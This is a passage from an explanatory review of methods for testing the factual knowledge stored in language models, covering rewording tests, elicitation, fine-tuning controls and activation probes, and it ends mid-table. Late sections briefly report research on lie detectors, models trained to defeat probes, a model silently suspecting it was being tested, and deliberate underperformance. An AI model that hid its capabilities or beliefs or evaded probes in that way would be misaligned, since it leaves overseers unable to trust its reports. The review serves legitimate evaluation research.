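The scoring was generous because it counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the next 50 tokens. On new wordings, the average probability of the right answer across the five relations rose only from about 0 to 0.17. Still, the contrast with Allen-Zhu and Li's 9.7 per cent is large, and differences in the training text probably explain much of it. Wu and colleagues' facts had no other sentences around them, so the model could not attach an answer to someone's birth date or university. Their models had also learned from earlier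 training what a question about someone's mother means. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, the closest equivalent is the birth date, which came straight after the name and was by far the easiest detail to extract.

### When question training succeeds

*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (Xu and Chen, 2025) analyses mathematically when fine-tuning on some facts lets a model answer questions about others. In its simplified model, each training sentence contains a person, a phrase such as "was born in" or "hails from", and an answer. The model stores the answer under the phrases it saw with that person. A question contains the person's name but none of these phrases, so fine-tuning has to teach the model that the question format stands for all of them. Fine-tuning can do this without covering every person, as long as it covers enough of the phrases.

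Let R be the number of phrases in use, K the number that the model saw for each fact in the fine-tuning data, and Q the number of facts in that data. If Q is large enough compared with R, the error rate on the remaining facts is at most

R × exp(−QK² / (2R²)).

With 300 facts in the fine-tuning data and 20 phrases, five of them used for each fact, this limit is about 0.2 per cent. If the model saw only one phrase per fact, the same guarantee would require 7,500 facts. Xu and Chen prove that when QK/R is too small, the error rate stays above a fixed level, however well the model has stored the facts.

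In both cases, the model reaches nearly the lowest possible loss in pre-training. The same pre-trained model can succeed or fail depending only on how many questions it sees afterwards, so loss on the original sentences cannot predict which will happen.

Xu and Chen's experiments support the general pattern. GPT-2 answered more questions about film directors correctly when it had seen more phrasings of each fact and been fine-tuned on more questions. But the formula does not reliably predict error rates on real text. Allen-Zhu and Li used 46 templates for birth dates, one per person, and fine-tuned on questions about 50,000 people. With these numbers, the formula gives an error rate below 0.1 per cent, but Allen-Zhu and Li's model got two thirds of the birth dates wrong. Xu and Chen's model has a single layer and ignores word order. Its training sentences state one fact each, so it leaves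 out the effect of surrounding sentences that Allen-Zhu and Li found with their probes.

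## Testing knowledge by rewording questions and by elicitation

Two models can have equally low loss on a text even if only one of them can answer questions about a fact in that text, so an obvious further test is to question the model. In a rewording test, researchers ask about the fact in a form that the training text probably did not use. For example, they can call the country Austria or Österreich, and they can ask for the capital of Austria or for the country whose capital is Vienna. A model that has stored the fact independently of any one sentence should answer every version correctly.

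### Different wordings

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, built an early test of this kind called ParaRel. It has 328 fill-in-the-blank sentences for 38 relations, or about nine ways of stating each one. For example, "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___" should both get the same television network as the answer. They tested BERT and similar models, which had to choose from a list of answers for each relation.

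With one standard sentence per relation, the larger version of BERT completed 48.1 per cent of the facts correctly. It was right with at least one sentence for 65.7 per cent of the facts, but with every sentence for only 29.5 per cent. For instance, it correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with "Amsterdam", but completed "Adriaan Pauw is native to" with "Madagascar". BERT would therefore know more than twice as many facts under the "some context" definition of knowledge as under the "every wording" definition.

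Consistent answers alone do not show that a model knows a fact, since it may give the same wrong answer to every wording. When Elazar and colleagues trained the smaller version of BERT for consistency alone, the share of pairs of wordings that produced the same answer rose from 58.2 to 80.8 per cent, but accuracy fell from 45.6 to 16.9 per cent.

Later work supports the use of many wordings. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) found that varied prompts brought out more facts than the single best template did. Rewording can also help when benchmark questions have leaked into the training data. In *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a language model reduce each benchmark question to its subject, the attribute being asked about and any necessary context. They estimated that the models they tested knew about a fifth of the material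 in two benchmarks only by rote. Some failures on the reduced questions may instead be due to their unusual format.

### Different names

A test can also keep the question's wording and change only the name of the person or thing it asks about. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) did this in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, taking alternative names from Wikipedia redirects such as "NYT", which leads to the article on *The New York Times*. They asked 13 models about each of the 14,672 facts in their dataset, RedirectQA, first using the title of the Wikipedia article and then an alternative name.

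All the models got some facts right under one name and wrong under another. Small spelling changes, such as "J M Coetzee" for "J. M. Coetzee", had the least effect. Aliases and abbreviations had a larger effect, and initialisms such as "NYT" were especially difficult. Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but gave it as actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back.

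In a pilot study with Pythia-12B and a different dataset, switching between the article title and an alternative name changed whether the answer was right in 23.7 per cent of 14,489 comparisons. The model was right only with the title in 2,821 comparisons and only with the alternative name in 608. A test that uses only the standard name will therefore miss some facts that the model can produce.

A model may also fail under an alias because it has not learned whom or what the alias refers to. For example, it may have learned what David Guetta does for a living but not that he is Jack Back. When Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B whether two names belonged to the same thing, its accuracy, averaged over matching and non-matching pairs, was 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. A fair test would first check that the model recognises the alias. But unfamiliar aliases do not explain all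 the failures. Pythia-12B recognised initialisms about as well as long versions of names, yet its answers changed more often with initialisms.

Models do not seem to store facts entirely separately under each name either. In the models with public training data, accuracy was higher for things the data mentioned more often across all their names, even after the researchers allowed for how often the particular name appeared. The association was weak but present in all ten of these models.

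### Stored facts that models fail to recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested whether models give wrong answers because they never stored the fact or because they cannot recall it. With the help of a language model, they chose 2,150 facts from Wikipedia that would be hard to guess from the preceding text. One is that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each fact:

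- Two questions test encoding. One gives the article's text up to the bassist's name and asks the model to continue. The other gives nearly the same text but ends by asking who the bassist was.
- Four questions test knowledge without the article. Two ask for the bassist and two, the reversed questions, ask for the band. One question in each pair stays close to the article's wording and the other is more conversational.
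- Four more questions repeat the knowledge questions in multiple-choice form.

Thirteen models answered each question eight times without reasoning and eight times with it. Reasoning here means that the model writes intermediate text before it answers. The grade of a question, g(q), is the number of right answers divided by the number of right and wrong answers, leaving out those too vague to judge. A model then

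encodes a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding questions, and

knows a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four knowledge questions.

Calderon and colleagues ran all their encoding tests without reasoning, so that the model had less chance to work out a fact it had not stored. They sorted the facts into five "knowledge profiles". The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile for three of the models.

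| Profile | Meaning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Recall failure | Encoded, but not known even with reasoning | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Direct recall | Encoded, and known without reasoning | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, but known only with reasoning | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, but known with reasoning | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

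Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98 per cent of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95 per cent. But without reasoning, these models failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts despite having encoded them. Models trained to reason recovered 40 to 65 per cent of such facts by reasoning. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models mainly encoded more facts. Encoding failures fell from 85 per cent of facts in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23 per cent in the 27-billion-parameter model, while recall failures rose from 13 to 32 per cent.

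The encoding test is close to a test for low loss. As in teacher forcing, the model receives the true preceding text, typically about 100 words, and is then tested on the tokens that state the fact. The answers were sampled at random from the model's probabilities, so an answer that appears more than half the time probably has a probability above one half, or a total loss below 0.69 nats. The match is only approximate, partly because the researchers accepted any correct phrasing and told the models to answer briefly.

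The results therefore give a rough estimate of how often step 5 of the argument fails. GPT-5 knew 65 per cent of the facts it had encoded when it answered without reasoning, and 87 per cent when it could use reasoning. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 47 and 59 per cent. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because encoding requires a correct answer to one question out of two and knowledge requires correct answers to all four. But GPT-5 failed at least one of the two direct questions for 17 per cent of the facts it had encoded. The facts all came from Wikipedia, and models may store fewer facts from less prominent sources.

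In 104 comparisons, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in success rate between questions worded like the article and conversational ones. Recent models were trained on much more varied text than BERT, which may explain the contrast with ParaRel. Equal success rates could also hide differences on individual facts, since a model might answer 70 of 100 questions correctly under each wording without getting the same 70 right.

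### Recognising an answer

Reversing the direction of the questions mattered more. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded, and both reversed questions correctly for 74 per cent. This is a much milder form of the reversal curse than the one seen in models trained on invented facts. When the questions were multiple-choice, nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the link in both directions but could not always recall it in the reverse direction.

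The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The reversed multiple-choice question lists "Love and Money" as an option, so the model can start from each band and recall its bassist. It may need only the band-to-bassist link given in the article to pick the right band. Recognising the answer is still evidence that a model has stored something about the fact, if the wrong options are plausible and the model scores well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

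### Examples and hints

When a model fails a question about a fact it may have stored, researchers can try to elicit the fact by changing the prompt, sampling repeatedly, having the model reason before it answers, or fine-tuning it. Each of these methods can also help a model that has not stored the fact answer correctly, so researchers need a control before they can count a right answer as evidence of storage.

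Solved examples in the prompt show a model what kind of answer to give. But if every example about someone's occupation has the answer "politician", the model may repeat "politician" and be right by chance. Nishida and colleagues avoided this by giving 15 examples with each question, one from each of the 15 other relations.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gives the model a stronger hint, the first token of the right answer. The model has to supply the rest, but the hint rules out many wrong answers. As a control, the study also gives wrong first tokens that begin the same type of answer and have the same prior probability. Without this control, a model that is merely good at completing names could appear to remember the fact.

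### Prompts that learn the answers

A computer can also search for a prompt that works better than a handwritten one. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, replaced the words around the subject and the blank with lists of numbers that BERT could process like words. They adjusted these numbers until BERT did well on 800 training facts for each relation, then tried the prompts on Petroni and colleagues' test. They did not change BERT's weights, and none of the training facts appeared in the test. Accuracy was 48.6 per cent, compared with 31.1 per cent for handwritten prompts and 42.2 per cent for an earlier search method.

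The tuned prompts may have outperformed the handwritten ones partly because they had picked up likely answers from the training facts, so the improvement does not prove that BERT had stored many more facts than the handwritten prompts revealed. A simple classifier trained only on those facts, without a language model, got 24.6 per cent of the test right. It had learned, for example, that an organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. Zhong and colleagues also tuned prompts for a network with BERT's design but random weights, which could not have stored any facts. It still gave some right answers, mostly by always producing the most common answer for a relation.

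To estimate the size of the problem, they randomised some or all of BERT's weights and trained it on the same facts as the simple classifier. They classed a test fact as easy if either model predicted it, and as hard otherwise.

| Prompt | Accuracy on easy facts | Accuracy on hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Tuned | 75.6% | 33.0% |

The improvement was 34.1 points on the easy facts but only 8.7 on the hard ones. The tuned prompts probably brought out some facts that handwritten ones had missed, but much of the improvement may have come from the training facts. The division into easy and hard facts is imperfect, because BERT may have stored many of the easy ones, and some of the hard ones may follow patterns that the controls did not detect. The experiment still shows that the number of right answers is not necessarily a lower bound on the number of facts the model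 has stored.

### Repeated sampling and reasoning

Sampling many answers to the same question can reveal a fact that the model recalls only occasionally, but it also gives a model that is guessing more chances to be right. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 100 answers to each question and counted how often at least one was right. One of their two tests used only relations with many possible answers, which makes lucky guesses less likely. Calderon and colleagues' majority rule is a stricter safeguard, but it rejects facts that a model recalls only occasionally.

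Someone must also already know the right answer to pick it out from 99 wrong ones. Such a result can be good evidence that the model has encoded the fact, but a user who asks once will usually get a wrong answer. Even extensive sampling may miss a stored fact, because some models internally rank a right answer first but never produce it.

Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off. On both tests, all three models gave at least one right answer to more questions with reasoning on, sometimes almost twice as many. Most of the questions asked for a single fact, and reasoning did not help more on the complex questions than on the simple ones.

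Part of the benefit of reasoning came from additional computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this raised the model's accuracy on a single attempt from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on one test and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on the other. The filler contains no clue to the answer, so this is good evidence that the model had stored some of the facts it could not otherwise recall. On one test, the benefit declined when the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

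The content of the reasoning helped too. Without reasoning, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings and answered correctly. Gekhman and colleagues then extracted the facts from its reasoning, removed any that gave the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. The model again named the right king, but it did not when given meaningless text of similar length instead.

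Removing the answer stops a model from copying it, but the model may still infer it. For example, a list of the first nine kings makes it easier to work out the tenth, although his name must still come from the weights. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered only 5 to 20 per cent of the facts that models had not encoded, far below the rate for encoded facts. This suggests that reasoning mainly helps models recall facts. But a model that has not encoded a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it, so the comparison does not rule out inference.

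Reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On one of Gekhman and colleagues' tests, the final answer was right 71.1 per cent of the time when every fact in the reasoning was correct, and 32.2 per cent when at least one was false. Harder questions produce more errors in both the reasoning and the final answer, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. A wrong answer after reasoning may therefore result from a false statement in the reasoning rather than from the model lacking the fact.

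### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can elicit knowledge very effectively, but it changes the weights, so it can also add knowledge. If a model answers a question correctly after being fine-tuned on that question and its answer, we can't tell whether it knew the answer before. Researchers therefore train on some facts and test on others. This works well for Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people, because learning one person's birth date reveals nothing about another's. It is less reliable for real facts, because the model can learn patterns from the training facts, as Zhong and colleagues' prompts did.

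A good control is to give the same fine-tuning to a model that has never seen the test facts. If it improves as much, the answers probably came from the fine-tuning. A network with random weights is a weak control, because it also lacks the general knowledge of language that would help it learn patterns from the training facts. A better control would be a model pre-trained on the same data without the texts that state the test facts, but training one takes a lot of compute if the model is large, and removing those texts is difficult when the facts are widely known.

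Fine-tuning is also less likely to supply the answers when the model is tested on relations that were not used in the fine-tuning. Elazar and colleagues trained the smaller version of BERT on three relations, using both their consistency goal and fill-in-the-blank training, and tested it on 25 others. The share of facts it got right in every wording rose from 27.3 to 33.2 per cent. Fill-in-the-blank training alone raised it to 30.9 per cent, so about three fifths of the improvement may have come from familiarity with the task.

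Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, can also improve its access to facts in its weights. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports this improvement in reasoning models, and finds that they do not use their best reasoning for recall by default. Researchers use fine-tuning in a similar way to check whether knowledge remains after unlearning.

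### What success and failure show

When controls rule out guessing, clues and new learning, a correct answer shows that the model has stored at least that fact. Correct answers therefore set a lower bound on the model's knowledge, and it may also know facts that it failed to produce. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes this point about AI capabilities generally and argues that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited everything a model can do. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a claim that a model cannot do something is only as good as the effort made to elicit it.

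Anyone who reports a failure should therefore say how they tried to elicit the knowledge. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that without this information, a claim about a model's capabilities applies only to the configuration tested. It cites results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which better elicitation made more difference on some tasks than switching to another version of the model. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) raises the possibility that a model may also underperform on purpose, for instance because its developer trained it to do so.

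A model's failure to produce a fact is stronger evidence that it lacks the fact when the same method works on facts the model has been shown to store. Calderon and colleagues' results allow a rough calculation for GPT-5. Without reasoning, it failed the knowledge test for 35 per cent of the facts it had encoded and nearly all of those it had not, so failure was a little under 3 times as likely for a fact it had not encoded. When it was also allowed to reason, the failure rates were about 13 and 83 per cent, which made failure between 6 and 7 times as likely for an unencoded fact. But GPT-5 had encoded so many of the facts that even after this stronger test, about three quarters of its failures were on facts it had encoded.

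The known cases should also resemble the fact in question. Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled 84.6 per cent of the facts it had encoded from the most visited Wikipedia pages, but only 63.3 per cent of those from the least visited. A researcher who checked this method only on popular facts would expect it to miss about 15 per cent of stored facts, but it misses about 37 per cent of obscure ones.

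## Testing knowledge by reading a model's internal states

A model that fails every question about a fact may still have stored it. Researchers who can run the model on their own computers can look for the fact in its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. They usually use a probe, a small classifier like the one Allen-Zhu and Li used to find out when a model could identify a person's employer.

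### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. She labels 2,000 statements as true or false, runs the model on each, and records the activations h from one layer at the last token. A linear probe turns these numbers into a probability:

p = σ(θ·h + b).

Here θ is a list of weights, one for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ and b, but not the model's own weights, so that p is high for true statements and low for false ones. The researcher then scores the probe by its accuracy on new statements.

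A probe's high accuracy may mean that the activations contain the information, or that the probe learned the task from its labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples could learn any task from them. A probe for birthplaces could learn from its training labels that people with Italian names tend to come from Italian cities, much as Zhong and colleagues' tuned prompts picked up likely answers. It could then get many birthplaces right even if the model had stored none of them.

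### Control tasks

To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang gave it a second task with random answers. Their real task was to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, using 45 possible tags and the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. If "cat" drew the tag for adverbs, "adverb" was the right answer for every "cat". ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They then calculated

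selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

All three probes do equally well on the real task. But the network with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost any set of tags, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the input word more easily from the first layer.

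*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when a probe has low selectivity, we cannot tell whether it used information in the activations or memorised the answers. Low selectivity therefore does not prove that the activations lack the information.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task looks nothing like natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it always has the same tag in the control task, which therefore favours pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which a new kind of probe scored lowest on selectivity, while the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to describe the labels to someone who already has the activations, instead of measuring accuracy. A probe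 that has to memorise a lot needs more bits.

More recent controls test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning will lead the model to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffled the labels among states from the same position. The probes' score is the chance that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. The real probes beat the control by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so they were detecting more than position. A similar control for birthplaces would shuffle the answers among people with similar names.

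### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A selective probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (Sakarvadia, 2024) describes how to check this by editing the activations and seeing whether the model's output changes as expected.

With a linear probe, the simplest edit adds a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations:

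h′ = h + αθ.

This raises the value inside σ by α times the squared length of θ. For example, if θ has length 1 and α is 4, a value of −2 becomes +2, and the probe's probability rises from 0.12 to 0.88. Since the edit is designed to change the probe's output, the evidence has to come from the model's own output, which the later layers compute from the edited activations. If the edit makes the model write "Paris" where it would have written "London", and random edits of the same size do not, the model probably uses the information the probe detects.

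Sakarvadia gives the example of Othello-GPT, a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Researchers trained probes to read the position of the pieces from its activations. When they used the probes to alter the position represented in the activations, the model's next move changed as they expected.

Sakarvadia's own experiments use prompts that refer to something without naming it. For one prompt, she added the words "The Great Barrier Reef" to the activations of GPT-2 Small. Such additions often made the right next word more probable, by up to 424 per cent. This shows that the model can use the name when it is supplied. But the researcher supplied it, as with a hint in a prompt, so a better answer does not show that the model had retrieved the name.

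Edits can also understate or overstate how much the model uses the information. If the model has a second copy elsewhere, changing one copy will have little effect. A large edit may produce activations that no real text would, and the model's response to those may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

### Right answers that a model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used probes to test whether models store more facts than their outputs reveal. For each question, they collected correct answers and plausible wrong ones, then gave every answer a score. Their measure of knowledge is

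K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer).

The full definition averages K over every wording of the question, but the experiments used only one. A K of 1 means every correct answer outranks every wrong one. This standard is stricter than labelling separate statements true or false, because a model can label a wrong answer false without being able to identify the right one.

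K depends on the scoring method. Gekhman and colleagues call a method external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and tested three of these:

- the probability of the answer given the question, or exp(−ℓ) for a total loss of ℓ
- the same probability adjusted for length, which is 1 divided by the answer's perplexity
- the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

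The internal method was a linear probe that read the model's activations after the question and answer. Comparing it with the first two methods tests whether the loss on an answer reveals everything the model has stored about that answer.

The next table shows the scores for one question put to Gemma 2 9B, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

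| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Adjusted for length | "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
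| K | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model would usually have answered "BMW", and only the probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones. But the probe gave "Volvo" only an 8 per cent chance of being correct. A perfect K means that the ranking is right, but the probe can still give every answer a low chance of being correct.

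The main study covered about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions were about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, because these are hard to guess. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. Another language model marked the answers, and it was more than 99 per cent accurate when checked by hand. The researchers trained the probe on other questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong one the model also gave.

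The probe gave a higher K than any external method for every model and every type of question. Its average advantage over the best external method was 40 per cent, equivalent to raising K from 0.50 to 0.70, and ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. The best external method was always to ask the model whether an answer was true, so the models were better at checking answers than at producing them.

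For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The probe still ranked the correct answer above every wrong one in some of these cases, which made up 9 per cent of all questions. The figure was 7.2 per cent when Gekhman and colleagues counted only cases where the model gave the correct answer a probability below 0.01. An answer with a probability of 0.01 would almost certainly appear in 1,000 samples, so most of these answers were probably much less likely than that. An answer with a probability of 0.001 has a total loss of 6.9 nats. If the probe is right about these facts, high loss on an answer is poor evidence that the model lacks the fact.

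There are good reasons to trust the ranking. The researchers removed overlaps between the training and test questions, so the probe is unlikely to have learned the answers from its labels. It also doesn't seem to have simply learned to rank answers higher when the model assigns them high probability. It could have learned that rule, because its correct training examples were the model's first choices, but it would then have ranked a never-sampled answer near the bottom.

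The size of the gap is less certain. The definition of hidden knowledge requires the internal method to beat every possible external one, and three is a small sample of those. One marking error can also turn an imperfect ranking into a perfect one. The probe may be relying on which names tend to go together, such as a singer and a record label that specialises in the right kind of music. Training the same probe on a model that had never seen the facts would show how much these associations contribute to its score.

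Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. Accuracy would have reached 32 per cent if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

Calderon and colleagues suggest another explanation for these results. A model may be able to recall a fact in the right context even if the fact seems accessible only through its activations. Gekhman and colleagues used a single prompt for each question and told the models to return only the answer, which left no room for reasoning. Calderon and colleagues also doubt that internal measures reliably show whether a model has encoded a fact, which is one reason they rely on answers alone.

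On both explanations the fact is in the weights, but they differ on whether the model knows it under the "some context" definition of knowledge. If Calderon and colleagues are right, the model does know it, and a better prompt would show this. If no prompt would work, the definition excludes a fact that the model can rank perfectly. Their explanation is plausible for many of the facts, given how much reasoning and context helped in their WikiProfile tests, but it is hard to refute because nobody can try every context.

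### Probing for what a model takes to be true

An ordinary probe needs labels, so researchers can train it only on statements whose truth they already know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average activations for each type of statement, which removes most of the difference between "Yes" and "No" themselves. It then trains a probe to give the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise

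[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to nearly one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when the probe gives at least one of them a low probability. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the total is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the first term is zero but the second is 0.25. The formula doesn't determine which group of statements is the true one, so for scoring, the researchers chose whichever assignment gave higher accuracy.

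Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method was right 71.2 per cent of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for any general bias towards one option, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. Burns and colleagues also put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the method's accuracy on that model did not fall. This suggested that a probe could recover the correct answer from a model's internal states even when the model's output was false. However, few of the datasets tested stored facts, and many tested whether a model could identify the sentiment or topic of a text in the prompt.

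Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the formula does not single out truth. A probe can get a perfect score of zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter k. It only has to set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it does not. The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether it does.

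Researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to chance (50 per cent), and many of them detected the added word perfectly. When the prompt instead said what someone called Alice thought of the review, the probes predicted Alice's opinion. The effect was weaker in an instruction-tuned model, where the prompt had to repeat Alice's opinion to produce as clear a result. Plots of the activations still showed a difference between positive and negative reviews, so the information was present, but the method had picked out whichever feature was most prominent.

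Alice's opinion is a more serious problem than "Banana" and "Shed". A model trained to predict text has to keep track of what the people in the text believe, and those beliefs are as consistent as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have trouble separating a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features by normalising activations in clusters before the search. This may remove "Banana" and "Shed", but it does not identify whose opinion the remaining feature represents.

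The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann identified shortcomings in such methods in 2023. Their follow-up, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), argues that part of the problem is that the field lacks a rigorous account of what it would mean for a model to represent a belief. It draws on decision theory and formal epistemology to propose conditions that an internal representation should meet.

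Some later work infers beliefs from answers instead. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) credits a model with a belief when its answers to related questions agree, and finds that larger models pass this check more often. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin, 2026) estimates a model's degree of belief from some of its outputs and uses the estimate to predict its responses to new prompts, which works well for highly capable models. Neither method requires the belief to be true, so both test only part of what knowledge requires.

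Lie detection is the hardest use of truth probes, because the probe has to work when a model's answers conflict with what it knows. Testing a lie detector therefore requires independent evidence of what the model knows. In the data used by *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a wrong answer counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and answers correctly without that instruction. The probe's labels therefore depend on an ordinary question test, and errors in that test can make the labels wrong.

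*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) used a harder test, evaluating four lie detectors on 13 models that had acquired hidden beliefs in training. When a prompt told models to lie, the detectors had worked better on more capable models. On the models with hidden beliefs, the three detectors that relied on activations or token probabilities did much worse. The fourth, which read the models' written reasoning, scored 0.82, where guessing would score 0.5. But it had an advantage, because Cooney had confirmed the beliefs by reading that same reasoning and had selected ones that were visible there. He concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what models believe.

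A model can also learn to defeat a probe. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) includes a model trained to do this, and recommends using probe readings as one signal among several. Using probes to check whether unlearning has worked carries the same risk.

Newer tools translate activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. In a pre-release check of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, and other methods supported this. The training directly rewards accurate reconstruction but not faithful descriptions. Tests of factual knowledge also face a version of the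 problem Hewitt and Liang raised, because the copy that writes the description has the model's knowledge too. If it names someone's birthplace, the name may have come from its own weights rather than from the activation.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, argues that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly, because models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. He gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better at this than earlier Claude models. He also reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards work that can improve safety within about 18 months.

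### Comparing the tests

The table compares probing with the other tests of a model's factual knowledge. The last two columns list known reasons why each test may overestimate or underestimate that knowledge.

| Test | Access needed | A positive result shows | A negative result shows | Too much credit | Too little credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss on a text | Token probabilities | The model predicts the text well overall | The model predicts the text poorly overall | Familiar style, copying within the text, memorised wording | Unfamiliar style or format |
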